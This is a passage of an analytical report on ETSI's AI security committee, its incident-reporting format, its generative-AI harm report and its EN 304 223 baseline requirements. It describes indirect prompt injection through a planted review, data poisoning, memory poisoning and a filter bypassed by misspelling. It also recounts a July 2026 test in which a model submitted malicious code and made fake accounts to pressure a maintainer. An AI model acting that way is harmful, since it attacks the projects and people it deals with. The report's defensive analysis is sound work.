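The committee's other reports cover narrower subjects. The traceability report covers how to verify a model's origin, integrity and ownership. The collaborative AI report covers systems in which AI programs work with one another or with people. According to KIOS, the privacy report treats privacy as one component of AI security. The telecom report applies the committee's work on threats and defences to operators' networks.

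GR SAI 013 gives the industry group's rules for proofs of concept, trial projects meant to show that an idea works in practice. It is unclear whether anyone carried one out. The platform specification cites no results from such a trial, so its requirements rest on analysis rather than published evidence that the components work together.

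## The change from industry group to technical committee

When the industry group elected a new chair in February 2023, ETSI (2023) widened the meaning of the group's name. SAI stood for Securing Artificial Intelligence, but ETSI said the "S" could also mean safe, societal and suitable, because AI needed to be more than secure. ETSI acknowledged that the boundaries of AI and the meaning of "secure" were uncertain, and promised more collaboration with other ETSI groups and the industries they represent.

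The wider reading later went into the technical committee's terms of reference, but Cadzow, the committee's chair, told a conference in February 2024 that the "S" didn't extend to ethics. ETSI expects requirements to be unambiguous and testable, and he doubted that anyone could write an ethical requirement that was both. In one of his examples, an AI that runs a milking shed might refuse to separate a calf from its mother. People disagree about whether that would be right, so an assessor would have no agreed answer to test against. "Societal" and "suitable" raise the same difficulty, but Cadzow didn't explain how to write a testable requirement for either.

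### The announcement and the first meeting

On 17 October 2023, ETSI (2023) announced that the group would become a technical committee. ETSI said it was making the change because industry groups are not allowed to work on the European Commission's standardisation requests. It said these requests might concern the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, and NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations. The first two were still drafts at the time.

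In its activity report for 2023, ETSI said it also made the change because the members recognised that AI would need standards "for some time". If the two-year limit on industry groups applied from the start, the AI group was due for its second renewal around the time of the announcement, though ETSI doesn't mention this.

The legal barrier applied to the group, not to ETSI as a whole. ETSI already had a technical committee on cybersecurity, TC CYBER, and the AI group was working with it on possible harmonised standards for the AI Act. The group could have kept writing reports while TC CYBER turned them into standards. ETSI doesn't say why it preferred a new committee, but Cadzow's slides suggest a reason. He wanted the committee to be the "gravitational well" for AI security standards across ETSI, providing general guidance that individual industries could adapt. That role would have been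 harder for a group limited to its own reports and specifications.

The committee first met on 4 December 2023 and elected Scott Cadzow as chair. His consultancy, Cadzow Communications, had been a founding member of the industry group. ETSI (2023) reported that the committee had adopted 11 work items (planned documents) and expected to publish them over the next few months, but one of them, the specification on AI computing platforms, did not appear until May 2026.

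Cadzow's list two months later has 12 items, nine of them from the industry group. The three new items are a survey of organisations active in AI security, a set of critical security controls for AI, and a comparison of the AI Act with ETSI's own plans. The committee had also written to ENISA, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, and other bodies to propose cooperation.

### The rules for each kind of body

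ETSI's Directives cover industry groups and technical committees in separate chapters, both in the current edition and in the one that took effect three days before the committee's first meeting. The table combines the main rules from the Directives with details from ETSI's *Delegate's Guide* and list of document types.

| | Industry Specification Group | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI members | May take part | May take part |
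| Outside organisations | May take part without a vote if they sign an agreement | May attend as guests, with the chair's permission, for three meetings or six months, whichever is shorter |
| Votes | Each group sets its own rules | ETSI's general rules, with weighted votes |
| Documents | Group Reports and Group Specifications | Technical Reports, Technical Specifications, ETSI Standards, ETSI Guides and European Standards |
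| Duration | Up to two years, renewable | Permanent |
| Work under a Commission request | No | Yes |

For ETSI members, joining an industry group and joining a technical committee had become almost equally easy by the time of the change. Members used to need a separate agreement for each industry group, but the General Assembly dropped this rule in November 2022, according to ETSI's *Participating to ISGs without having to sign an ISG Member Agreement* (2022). They can now just register for a meeting, as ETSI's *How to get involved in an ISG* explains. An outside organisation could once follow the AI group's work for years as a participant, but today it has to join ETSI to stay beyond the guest period.

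iTeh's *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC*, a catalogue page, describes ETSI's technical committees as made up of national delegates. That is wrong, since members take part directly, as they did in the industry group.

Under ETSI's *Chair's Guide*, technical groups decide by consensus or by vote. The voting rules, which matter when consensus fails, can differ a great deal. Law Insider's *Authorized deviations from the ETSI Technical Working Procedures* reproduces the terms of an ETSI industry group on quantum-safe cryptography. Each member had one vote but could use it only after attending at least two of the last three physical meetings.

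Suppose, using invented numbers, that one manufacturer has 20 votes under a weighted system and five consultancies have one each. If the consultancies all opposed the manufacturer, they would win by five to one if every member had a single vote, but lose by 20 to five under the weighted system. If the AI group used a rule like the cryptography group's, the change to a technical committee moved influence towards its largest members.

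The change was not necessary for writing requirements, which the AI group could have put in the Group Specification it had already begun.

### What became of the group reports

Eight of the nine Group Reports now have successors:

| Group Report | Successor | Type | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001, threat ontology | TS 104 050 | Specification | March 2025 |
| 002, data supply chain | TR 104 048 | Report | January 2025 |
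| 004, problem statement | TR 104 221 | Report | January 2025 |
| 005, mitigation | TR 104 222 | Report | July 2024 |
| 006, hardware | None listed by May 2025 | Planned as a report | – |
| 007, explicability and transparency | TS 104 224 | Specification | March 2025 |
| 009, computing platforms | TS 104 033 | Specification | May 2026 |
| 011, deepfakes | TR 104 062 | Report | July 2024 |
| 013, proofs of concept | TR 104 067 | Report | April 2024 |

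In February 2024 Cadzow planned to update and republish the hardware report "very soon". It wasn't among the publications and active work that Cadzow listed in May 2025, or among the four latest documents on the committee's 2026 page, ETSI's *TC SAI*.

ETSI published all five successors that remained informative by January 2025, before any of the three specifications. It had expected to republish all four of the group's 2023 reports during 2024. It did so for the reports on deepfakes and proofs of concept, but was late with those on explicability and computing platforms, which it turned into specifications. Requirements probably take longer to agree on, because members know that someone may have to comply with them.

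The specifications cover how to model threats, document a system and build the platform it runs on. The reports on attacks against models, poisoned data and defences remained informative, meaning that they set no requirements, although ETSI had promised specifications in 2019. This was at least consistent with the group's advice against building standards around particular defences. The committee instead wrote general requirements in a separate document, which became EN 304 223.

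The group also left five unfinished reports, which the committee published as Technical Reports. Those on traceability and collaborative AI came out in February 2024, followed by privacy in April, security testing in July and telecoms in 2025. Cadzow's slides from May 2025 include a proposal to turn the privacy report into a specification covering the "right to be forgotten", with a way to ensure that nobody can recover data removed from an AI system. This would be difficult to test, because deleting a patient's record from a training set doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it.

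### A common format for AI incidents

Some of the committee's work had no predecessor in the industry group. One example is a pair of specifications on reporting AI incidents, published in March 2026 under the name AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE).

Security teams have long used a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each known software flaw a shared identifier. Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, but they structure their records differently and have no common way to find one another's. ETSI wanted to connect these collections without putting any one organisation in charge.

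ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) identifies three communities that would exchange information:

- independent organisations that collect incident reports;
- government authorities that run national repositories;
- companies that offer AI and deal with its vulnerabilities.

Part 1 specifies a directory entry with seven fields. Five are mandatory: the format version and the resource's type, name, address and contact. The resource can be a repository of incidents, a technical specification, extra information about incidents or another directory. If a regulator's directory includes the address of a university's directory, a program that reads the first can then read the second. Anyone can copy a directory or start a new one. The design follows a decentralised version of CVE supported by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

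ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) sets out an incident record with 30 fields, of which eight are mandatory. The table gives illustrative entries for these, based on the July 2026 test in which a model attacked a real software project. They are not taken from an actual report.

| Mandatory field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Version of the format | 1.0.1 |
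| Title | AI model attacks a software project during a test |
| Description | The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer |
| AI system's relation to the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Government body, with name and contact details |
| Supporting material | Link to the UK AI Security Institute's account |
| Severity | Hazard |
| Type of harm | Economic/property |

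ETSI defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The institute said that no harm resulted from its test, so "hazard" fits best. The submitter still has to choose a type of harm, which here means guessing what might have happened.

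The optional fields include the date, the country, the AI product, its developer, its level of autonomy and any steps for reproducing the incident. A valid record can therefore omit when and where the incident happened and which system was involved. If two databases held such records of the July test, it might be hard to tell that they described the same event. A shared identifier, which is what makes CVE so useful, would solve this problem. ETSI defines one in Part 1, but neither the directory entry nor the incident record has a dedicated field for it.

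One argument for requiring so little is that a provider may have to report an incident before it knows much about it. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act allows the first report to be incomplete. Neither specification creates a duty to report, so the format will matter only if authorities, companies or the operators of existing databases choose to use it.

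ETSI took nearly all the fields from the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria, and added the version number. It made some mistakes in copying. The OECD's severity options run from "hazard" to "disaster", but ETSI left out "disaster" and listed "incident" twice, although Part 1 defines an AI disaster. ETSI's list of AI tasks also omits "content generation", which is odd because the format was published more than three years after ChatGPT.

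People filling in a record can get around both gaps, because the written description allows free text. Software may not be able to, because the corresponding lists in the machine-readable version don't allow it. That version also has missing commas and placeholders marked "tbd", so a program can't read it as printed. Developers will have to repair it, and may do so differently from one another.

The format is also incomplete for the companies ETSI wants to include. A planned third part will cover security information. Until it appears, the record has no specific field for the weakness an attacker exploited. In May 2025 Cadzow described a scoring system that would accompany the format, but the two published parts contain only broad severity categories.

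ISO and IEC are developing a similar standard, ISO/IEC 25870. NIST describes the standard's working draft as a transformation of the same OECD framework. The proposed scope in BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents* covers incidents "that have occurred", so it may exclude hazards such as the July test. Because the two formats share an origin, converting records between them should be fairly easy. But if they diverge, a company might have to prepare each report twice.

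### The report on harm from generative AI

In its October 2023 announcement, ETSI promised attention to people at risk from AI-generated content. The main result so far is *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI*, a 36-page Technical Report (TR 104 159) published in January 2026. It covers copyright, prompt injection, misinformation, invented answers (hallucinations), loss of confidentiality, malicious code, spam and deepfakes. It also surveys laws and voluntary codes in nine countries and the EU.

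ETSI's general view is that people could cause all these harms without generative AI, which mainly makes them faster and larger. This is reasonable for spam, misinformation and faked images, but it makes no sense for prompt injection, which needs a language model to attack, or for hallucinations, which are the model's own errors.

The most useful part of the report describes countermeasures together with their limits:

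| Countermeasure | How it works | A limit that ETSI describes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filters | Software rejects requests for forbidden content | Users got sexual images of Taylor Swift from Microsoft Designer by misspelling her name |
| Provenance metadata | A file carries a record of its origin and editing | People who build tools to cause harm won't add it, and others can remove it |
| Red teaming | Testers try to make a model produce harmful content | Tests differ for each model, so the results are hard to compare |
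| Automatic detection | Software looks for signs of a fake | Compression on social media can hide the signs |
| Hash matching | Platforms compare files with fingerprints of known harmful content | Automatic removal of non-consensual content works only for images |

Metadata can also do harm if it becomes common. Viewers may distrust a genuine video because it has none, and someone caught on film behaving badly could claim that the recording is a deepfake.

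ETSI notes that many of the worst deepfakes are made with openly available models, whose filters users can remove, and are spread through encrypted messages, which platforms can't inspect. Most of the countermeasures in the table would therefore miss them. ETSI also lists services that help victims get such material removed, but many are American, which makes them less useful to readers in Europe.

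The chapter on copyright discusses how some artists poison training data by altering the pixels of their images, so that a model trained on the images without permission learns the wrong thing. ETSI's first suggestion to developers is to pay more attention to where their data comes from and whether they may use it. The supply chain report had treated people who tamper with data purely as attackers, but in this chapter the developer may be at fault.

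Other advice is thin or out of date. ETSI covers prompt injection here, which it left out of the reissued problem statement and mitigation report. But it gives only one sentence to defences against instructions hidden in emails or documents, recommending good data hygiene, evaluation, user training and "technical guardrails" without explaining how to build the guardrails. ETSI also tells readers to look for typing errors in suspicious emails, then acknowledges that generative AI has made some traditional training less effective.

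ETSI also wrote that current systems could not create working malware on their own, a judgement that already looked out of date after the July test.

In the report's conclusion, ETSI relates its advice to principles of "trustworthy AI" from another of its specifications, TS 104 119. One of these is that AI systems "shall operate equitably". Cadzow had considered this kind of ethical requirement unlikely to pass ETSI's tests, and the report gives an assessor no way to check this one.

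### Gains and costs

The committee has already used its power to draft a European Standard, with EN 304 223. Its eligibility for Commission requests has been less useful so far, at least for the AI Act. Cadzow reported in May 2025 that the Commission had not invited ETSI to take part in the request for that act. The committee's permanent status also helps, because somebody now has a lasting responsibility for correcting the documents, though the reissued reports show that this doesn't guarantee careful updates.

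The clearest disadvantage of the change, though it may not have been a large one, is that organisations outside ETSI can no longer take part for long without joining. The cryptography group charged outsiders 700 euros per person per meeting, so sending one person to three meetings cost 2,100 euros, the same amount ETSI charges public-interest organisations for full membership, which includes a vote. A commercial company might pay much more to join. None of ETSI's accounts of the transfer mentions an organisation that left because of it.

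Outsiders gained another way to influence the work. NSAI, the Irish standards body, invites people who aren't ETSI members to comment on ETSI standards through its website. This matters most for European Standards, because national bodies vote on those but not on specifications such as the ones on computing platforms and incident reporting.

The transfer also took up much of the committee's early effort. Cadzow counted 16 documents in its first 18 months, 12 of which began in the industry group. Five completed unfinished drafts, and seven replaced reports that were already public.

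## The baseline security requirements and European Standard EN 304 223

British officials wrote almost all of the requirements in EN 304 223, the committee's most prominent document, before ETSI published them. The document did not grow out of the industry group's reports. Its 72 provisions cover designing, building, running and retiring AI systems securely, and all of them apply to a small spam filter as well as a large language model.

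### From guidelines to a British code

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the American agency CISA published guidelines for developing AI systems securely. The guidelines are mainly for providers who use a model hosted by an organisation or reach one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023). The UK's science department, DSIT, then turned the guidelines into a draft code of practice. In the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, it proposed a voluntary code that it would later take to a global standards body.

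The consultation ran from May to August 2024. According to the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, it drew 123 responses, five from governments. Of the respondents, 80% supported the approach, 11% opposed it and 9% didn't know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the industry. They can also support a principle without checking whether its wording is testable.

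Many respondents wanted help putting the code into practice, so DSIT commissioned an implementation guide, according to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the department also added material on decommissioning AI systems. The UK government published the final text, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January 2025. It already used "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, to match the language of standards bodies.

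ETSI completed its own version, Technical Specification TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025, less than 11 weeks later. ETSI (2025) kept all 72 provisions almost word for word. It replaced "your system" with "the system" in the names of the principles, noted which roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act, and added two cross-references that seem to be swapped. The one for details on securing data refers to the clause on supply chains, and the one for provisions on open source refers to the clause on infrastructure, which doesn't mention open source.

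ETSI's announcement (2025) credited the specification to the technical committee and did not mention the British code. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) noted the omission and called the two texts "indistinguishable" at first glance. ETSI replied that DSIT and the NCSC had written the "precursor guidance" and that the specification would not have been possible without them. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, the committee's chair, Cadzow, also traced the specification to the British consultation.

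ETSI's members evidently added little to the text. There was nothing wrong with adopting it, since it had already been through a public consultation and the UK had announced its plan openly.

### The national vote

The specification needed the approval of national standards organisations to become a European Standard. ETSI submitted the draft for a combined public enquiry and vote, which ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. In the UK, the national standards body, BSI, gathered comments. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes an online session for industry on 6 November. Hall works for DSIT, which was promoting the standard.

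ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December, the day the vote closed, and published it that month as version 2.1.1. All 72 provisions are word for word the same as in the April specification. ETSI announced the standard on 14 January 2026, describing the text as "extensively reviewed" but giving no figures for the vote.

The most useful change was to the references. The specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying the text, including AI frameworks from Cisco and Amazon and a 2023 test version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Taken literally, this meant a company needed all of them to comply. The European Standard lists the same documents as background reading, which is not required for conformance.

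Several mistakes survived the vote:

- The definition of "affected entities" covers people and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems". ETSI probably meant "indirectly affected".
- The description of end-users refers to "the voluntary Code" without explaining which code this is. The British code is missing from the list of references.
- One of two definitions of training assumes labelled data, although developers train large language models mostly on text that nobody has labelled.

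None of these mistakes would make a system less secure, but they suggest that few people read the wording closely during the three-month enquiry.

### Scope and roles

The standard covers AI models and systems, including those with deep neural networks, such as generative AI. ETSI did not design it for academics who build and test systems only for research and will never deploy them. The standard defines an AI system broadly, as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

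ETSI assigns responsibilities to five groups:

- **Developers** create or adapt a model or system.
- **System operators** deploy a system in their own infrastructure, deploy one for a client, or maintain it.
- **Data custodians** control who may use the data, protect its integrity and set the policies for its use.
- **End-users** are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- **Affected entities** are other people and technologies that the system may affect, subject to the faulty definition.

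One organisation can have several roles. A bank that trains and runs its own fraud detector is both a developer and a system operator, and probably a data custodian too. The British code gives an example of a company outside its scope, a vendor that sells models but plays no part in developing or deploying them. ETSI didn't include this example.

Nearly all the duties fall on developers, operators and custodians, but in one provision ETSI also requires end-users to protect "sensitive data, such as training or test data". That makes sense for an employee with access to company files, but a consumer who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no training data to protect.

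### Five phases and thirteen principles

ETSI groups the principles into five phases of a system's life. In the table, a provision counts under "shall" if it contains at least one requirement, and under "should" if it contains only recommendations.

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| Secure design | 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance | 8 | 1 |
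| Secure design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Secure design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Secure development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Secure development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Secure development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Secure development | 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 |
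| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Secure maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 49 | 23 |

Two provisions on monitoring show the difference between "shall" and "should". System operators "shall log system and user actions", but they only "should analyse their logs" for anomalies and security breaches. An operator therefore has to keep logs to claim conformity, but doesn't have to read them.

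Some provisions contain both "shall" and "should". A company that works with an external provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment of the provider, but only "should" make sure that the provider follows the standard. The company may therefore hire a provider that does not follow it.

The recommendations are concentrated in the three principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring, where they make up 11 of the 15 provisions. In the other ten principles, 45 of 57 provisions contain requirements. ETSI is therefore strictest about training staff, managing assets and checking suppliers, which companies already do for ordinary software, and more lenient about the work that would reveal whether an AI system is misbehaving.

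### A customer-service assistant

Suppose an online furniture shop builds a customer-service assistant on a language model rented from another company through an API. The assistant reads product pages, customers' emails and order records, and can issue refunds of up to 50 euros.

The model company is a developer. The shop is also a developer, because it built a system around the model, and a system operator, because it runs that system. It is the data custodian for its order records, and its customers are the end-users. The table shows how five provisions apply to the shop. ETSI rarely specifies what evidence a company should keep, so the last column is illustrative.

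| Provision | Who must act | What the provision asks for | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4, external components | The shop | Shall assess the AI security risks of the rented model | A dated assessment, with the model company's answers to security questions |
| 5.1.2-6, permissions | The shop | Shall give the assistant only the access it needs | A list of permissions, and a test in which the payment system refuses a refund of 500 euros |
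| 5.2.3-3, evaluations | The shop | Shall re-run evaluations on a released model before using it | Test results with the model's version and the date |
| 5.4.1-1, security updates | The model company, then the shop | Shall provide updates where possible and notify the shop, which shall pass them on | The notice, and a record of when the shop installed the update |
| 5.4.2-1, logs | The shop | Shall log what the system and its users do | Records of emails, answers and refunds |

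The provision on permissions probably improves security the most. If the payment system enforces the limit, an attacker who takes control of the assistant still can't obtain more than 50 euros at a time. But an attacker who could trigger 200 refunds would get 10,000 euros, so the shop should go beyond the provision and also limit the total it refunds in a day.

The requirement on evaluations is harder to meet. To re-run the model company's tests, the shop needs to know what they were, but developers are only advised ("should"), not required, to share their findings with operators. The shop can write its own tests instead, at greater cost and probably with less expertise.

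The shop has a similar problem when the model changes. System operators must tell end-users, in this case the shop's customers, before they update a model. The model company must notify the shop of security updates, but ETSI only recommends that the company help the shop evaluate other changes, for example by offering a preview. If the company changed the model without warning, the shop would find out too late to tell its customers in advance. The shop could require notice in the contract if it had enough bargaining power.

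If the model company's documentation is poor, the shop may still use the model, but it must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and put controls in place. It must also share the justification with its customers "in an accessible way". Few shops would want to tell customers that they chose a badly documented model because it was the only one they could afford, so this requirement might persuade some to look for another supplier.

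### Poisoned data

ETSI covers data poisoning more thoroughly than any other AI-specific attack. Developers must document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it in the model. They must also check and clean data, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback. If they offer an API, they must apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits, which make it harder to poison a model quickly.

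ETSI accepts that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Its provisions are therefore more useful for tracing poisoned data than for keeping it out. Suppose a researcher reveals that someone tampered with a popular web page for two days in March. A developer who had recorded the page's address and the time of each download could check whether the poisoned version was in the training set. However, ETSI only recommends recording those two details. A developer who wrote "public web pages, collected in spring" could argue that this met the requirement to document the source, but that description would not help anyone find the page.

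Even after finding the poisoned page, the developer may need to retrain the model or return to an earlier version to undo the damage. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore "a known good state", but a company that can't tell when the poisoning began won't know which version to restore.

### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. The system's user does nothing wrong. In the furniture shop, the attacker might post a product review telling the assistant to send customers to a fake payment page. When another customer asks about the product, the assistant reads the review and may follow the instruction, because a language model cannot always tell such text from its operator's instructions.

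ETSI names indirect prompt injection in the introduction as one of the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software. It doesn't define the term, and it never mentions the attack in the provisions. Some of the provisions apply anyway:

- Developers and operators must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which would include the review.
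- The rule on permissions limits what a manipulated assistant can do in other systems.
- Developers, custodians and operators must check and clean inputs "when designing the model". The review arrives much later, so it is unclear whether this covers it.
- Developers should evaluate outputs to make sure that operators and end-users don't gain unintended influence over the system. The author of the review may be neither.

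The requirement to withstand attacks is the broadest of these and the hardest to apply. If "withstand" means that no attack ever works, hardly any developer of a language model can comply, because adaptive attackers succeed so often. If it means a reasonable effort by the developer, companies and assessors need to know how much effort is enough. ETSI writes that "a higher level of risk will remain" after a company has applied its controls, which favours the second reading.

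The shop's most reliable protection would be ordinary software outside the model. It could remove any link to another website before the customer sees the answer. ETSI neither requires nor recommends such a filter in the standard, although a risk assessment could lead the shop to install one.

### The older reports in the new standard

EN 304 223 cites none of the industry group's reports or their reissues. The only ETSI documents on its reference list are the implementation guide and a document on conformance assessment. It also lists the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, although NIST had published a newer edition by the time of the vote.

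Some of the group's ideas still appear in the provisions. The supply chain report recommended least privilege, logs at every stage and a record of where data came from, and all three are included. The problem statement described membership inference and model inversion, and ETSI now recommends that companies consider both when they analyse threats. The mitigation report suggested limiting API use to counter model stealing, and such limits are now an example of a required control. These ideas were common in the field, and the NCSC had helped found the industry group, so it is hard to tell which document they came from.

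ETSI also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they share, so that recipients can check them. It doesn't require developers to sign the hashes, although the supply chain report recommended this, so an intruder who could replace both the file and the hash on the developer's website would escape detection. The furniture shop gains nothing from the hashes, because it never receives the model's files.

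Much else is missing:

- The provisions mention neither evasion nor backdoors by name.
- They leave out the technical defences in the mitigation report, such as adversarial training and differential privacy.
- They use none of the measures of robustness or coverage from the testing report, and ETSI doesn't ask companies to choose a measure of their own.
- They cover attacks on AI, which was only one of the group's three aims in 2019.

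The standard reasonably left out particular defences, since many had already failed. Not mentioning backdoors is harder to justify, because ordinary tests can miss them entirely. A company that followed every testing provision might never look for one.

EN 304 223 covers the retirement of AI systems, unlike the problem statement, whose eight stages ended with upgrades. A company that retires a system must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The provision on transfers is confusing. If a company decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model, it must "securely dispose of these assets". Read literally, this would require two companies that agreed to share a model to destroy it. ETSI presumably meant that a seller should delete its remaining copies.

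### The implementation guide

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) is a 74-page Technical Report with examples of how to meet each provision. ETSI planned to base it on the British guide written by John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos who also co-leads work on a widely used list of the main risks to language model applications. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft of the British guide.

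The guide has a separate entry for each of the 72 provisions. ETSI wrote it for TS 104 223 and published it before the European Standard, but the provisions have the same numbers in both documents, so companies can use the guide with either. In its April announcement, ETSI promised case studies from several kinds of deployment and said the guide was partly for small and medium-sized companies. They are the most likely to need it, because a large developer already has security staff who can interpret a general requirement.

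The examples fill 54 pages, or about three quarters of a page per provision. The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, a subject of thousands of research papers, gets roughly one page. The guide is informative, so a company may ignore every example and meet the provisions in some other way. An assessor could not reject that company's approach on the basis of the guide alone.

### Conformance assessment

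A separate specification, TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)*, should help to settle such disputes. In the European Standard, ETSI says the specification gives guidance on how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). ETSI had probably not published it by July, when the four latest documents on the committee's page included specifications from March and May but not TS 104 216.

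The order of publication matters because each assessor chooses their own method when a standard has no agreed method of assessment. For the shop's assistant, one assessor might accept a written policy on permissions as proof that the shop had limited them. Another might insist on trying to get a large refund from the assistant. Both could issue a certificate, and a customer comparing the certificates would not know that only one assessor had tested the assistant.

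ETSI has published a more general specification on assessment, TS 104 008. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) describes it as a framework for auditing AI systems continuously, which is useful for systems that change after release. A single certificate for the furniture shop could become outdated as soon as the model company updated its model. But repeated audits still require agreement on what counts as meeting each provision.

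### Adoption by late 2026

National standards organisations had to announce the standard by 31 March 2026. By 30 September, they had to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The Estonian edition took effect on 31 December 2025, 11 months after the British code came out, and the Slovenian edition followed in January 2026. National organisations are obliged to adopt European Standards, so these editions don't show that any company in Estonia or Slovenia is using the standard.

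The British government has promoted the standard most actively. In January 2026, techUK, a trade association for technology companies, reported that DSIT wanted more of industry to use the standard and would soon update the British code to match it. The government's page for the code showed no update as of May 2026. The delay had little practical effect. The two sets of provisions were almost identical, so companies that had followed the code since early 2025 were already following nearly all of the standard.

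There is much less evidence of certification. Neither ETSI nor techUK named a certified company when they announced the standard. A catalogue page that sells ETSI's text lists BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV as certification bodies "for this standard", but it marks these listings as sponsored, so they aren't evidence of certificates. In October 2026 BSI launched AI assurance schemes covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). None of these is an assessment against the security baseline.

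Companies can still use the standard without a certificate. Hall suggests referring to it in internal policies, supplier requirements and procurement. For instance, a hospital buying a diagnostic model could require the supplier to meet all 49 "shall" provisions, plus any recommendations the hospital chose to make compulsory. That would be a practical way to make up for the standard's leniency on testing and monitoring.

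### General wording and missing thresholds

Hall calls the requirements "clear, testable", which is true of some. An assessor can easily check whether a company has published a vulnerability disclosure policy, released hashes or kept an inventory of its assets. Many other provisions depend on words such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "where possible", which leave room for disagreement.

No provision sets a numerical threshold, such as a deadline for fixing a known weakness or a maximum success rate for attacks. Developers must make sure every released model has "been tested as part of a security assessment process", but ETSI doesn't require the model to pass. If two companies test their assistants with the same 1,000 malicious instructions, and one assistant follows ten of them while the other follows 400, both companies have met the requirement to test. An assessor could argue that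 the second assistant doesn't "withstand" attacks, but the company could reply that ETSI doesn't define the word.

The provision on risk controls allows even more freedom. Operators must apply controls based on considerations that include cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A company willing to accept high risk could therefore justify doing very little, even if its customers bore most of that risk.

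The best defence of this approach is that a baseline has to suit very different systems. An acceptable error rate for a film recommendation would be dangerous in a medical device, and a threshold written in 2025 might soon be too easy or impossible to meet. The industry group gave a similar reason for not building standards around particular defences. But ETSI could have required each company to set its own target and publish the result. Its specification on explicability does something similar by requiring designers to publish a system's expected accuracy. Buyers could then have compared the two assistants, even without a universal threshold.

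CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI written with the AI Act in mind, may be more specific. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves a given security objective. The draft went out for national enquiry in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027.

Companies already had other guidance on the subject, including the NIST risk management framework, and participants in the discussion reported by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wanted to avoid duplicated effort. The British government responded by keeping its code and guide in line with ETSI's versions. That prevents a conflict between the British and European texts, but a company that sells in several markets may still have to show the same logs to different assessors under different rules.

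### Fit for AI agents

The provisions never mention AI agents, but several apply to them. The rule on permissions matters even more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can do more with its access. Operators must log the system's actions, and developers and operators must have tested plans for managing and recovering from incidents. A company that followed these provisions carefully would avoid some of the worst mistakes, such as giving an agent full access to the company's email and bank accounts when the agent only needed to read a calendar.

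The provisions on human oversight are weaker. Developers and operators "should" build in the capability for it, but this is only a recommendation. They must develop and maintain technical measures for oversight only if they rely on it to control a risk. If the furniture shop lets its assistant order replacement parts and negotiate deliveries with another company's agent, ETSI doesn't require the shop to have a person approve large orders or to be able to stop the assistant halfway through a task.

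No provision specifically addresses other problems with agents. An attacker might plant a false instruction in an agent's memory during one conversation, and the agent might act on it a week later. An agent might also pass its permissions to another agent that nobody has assessed. A threat analysis could cover both cases, but the three attacks that ETSI suggests including (data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference) do not involve an agent's actions.

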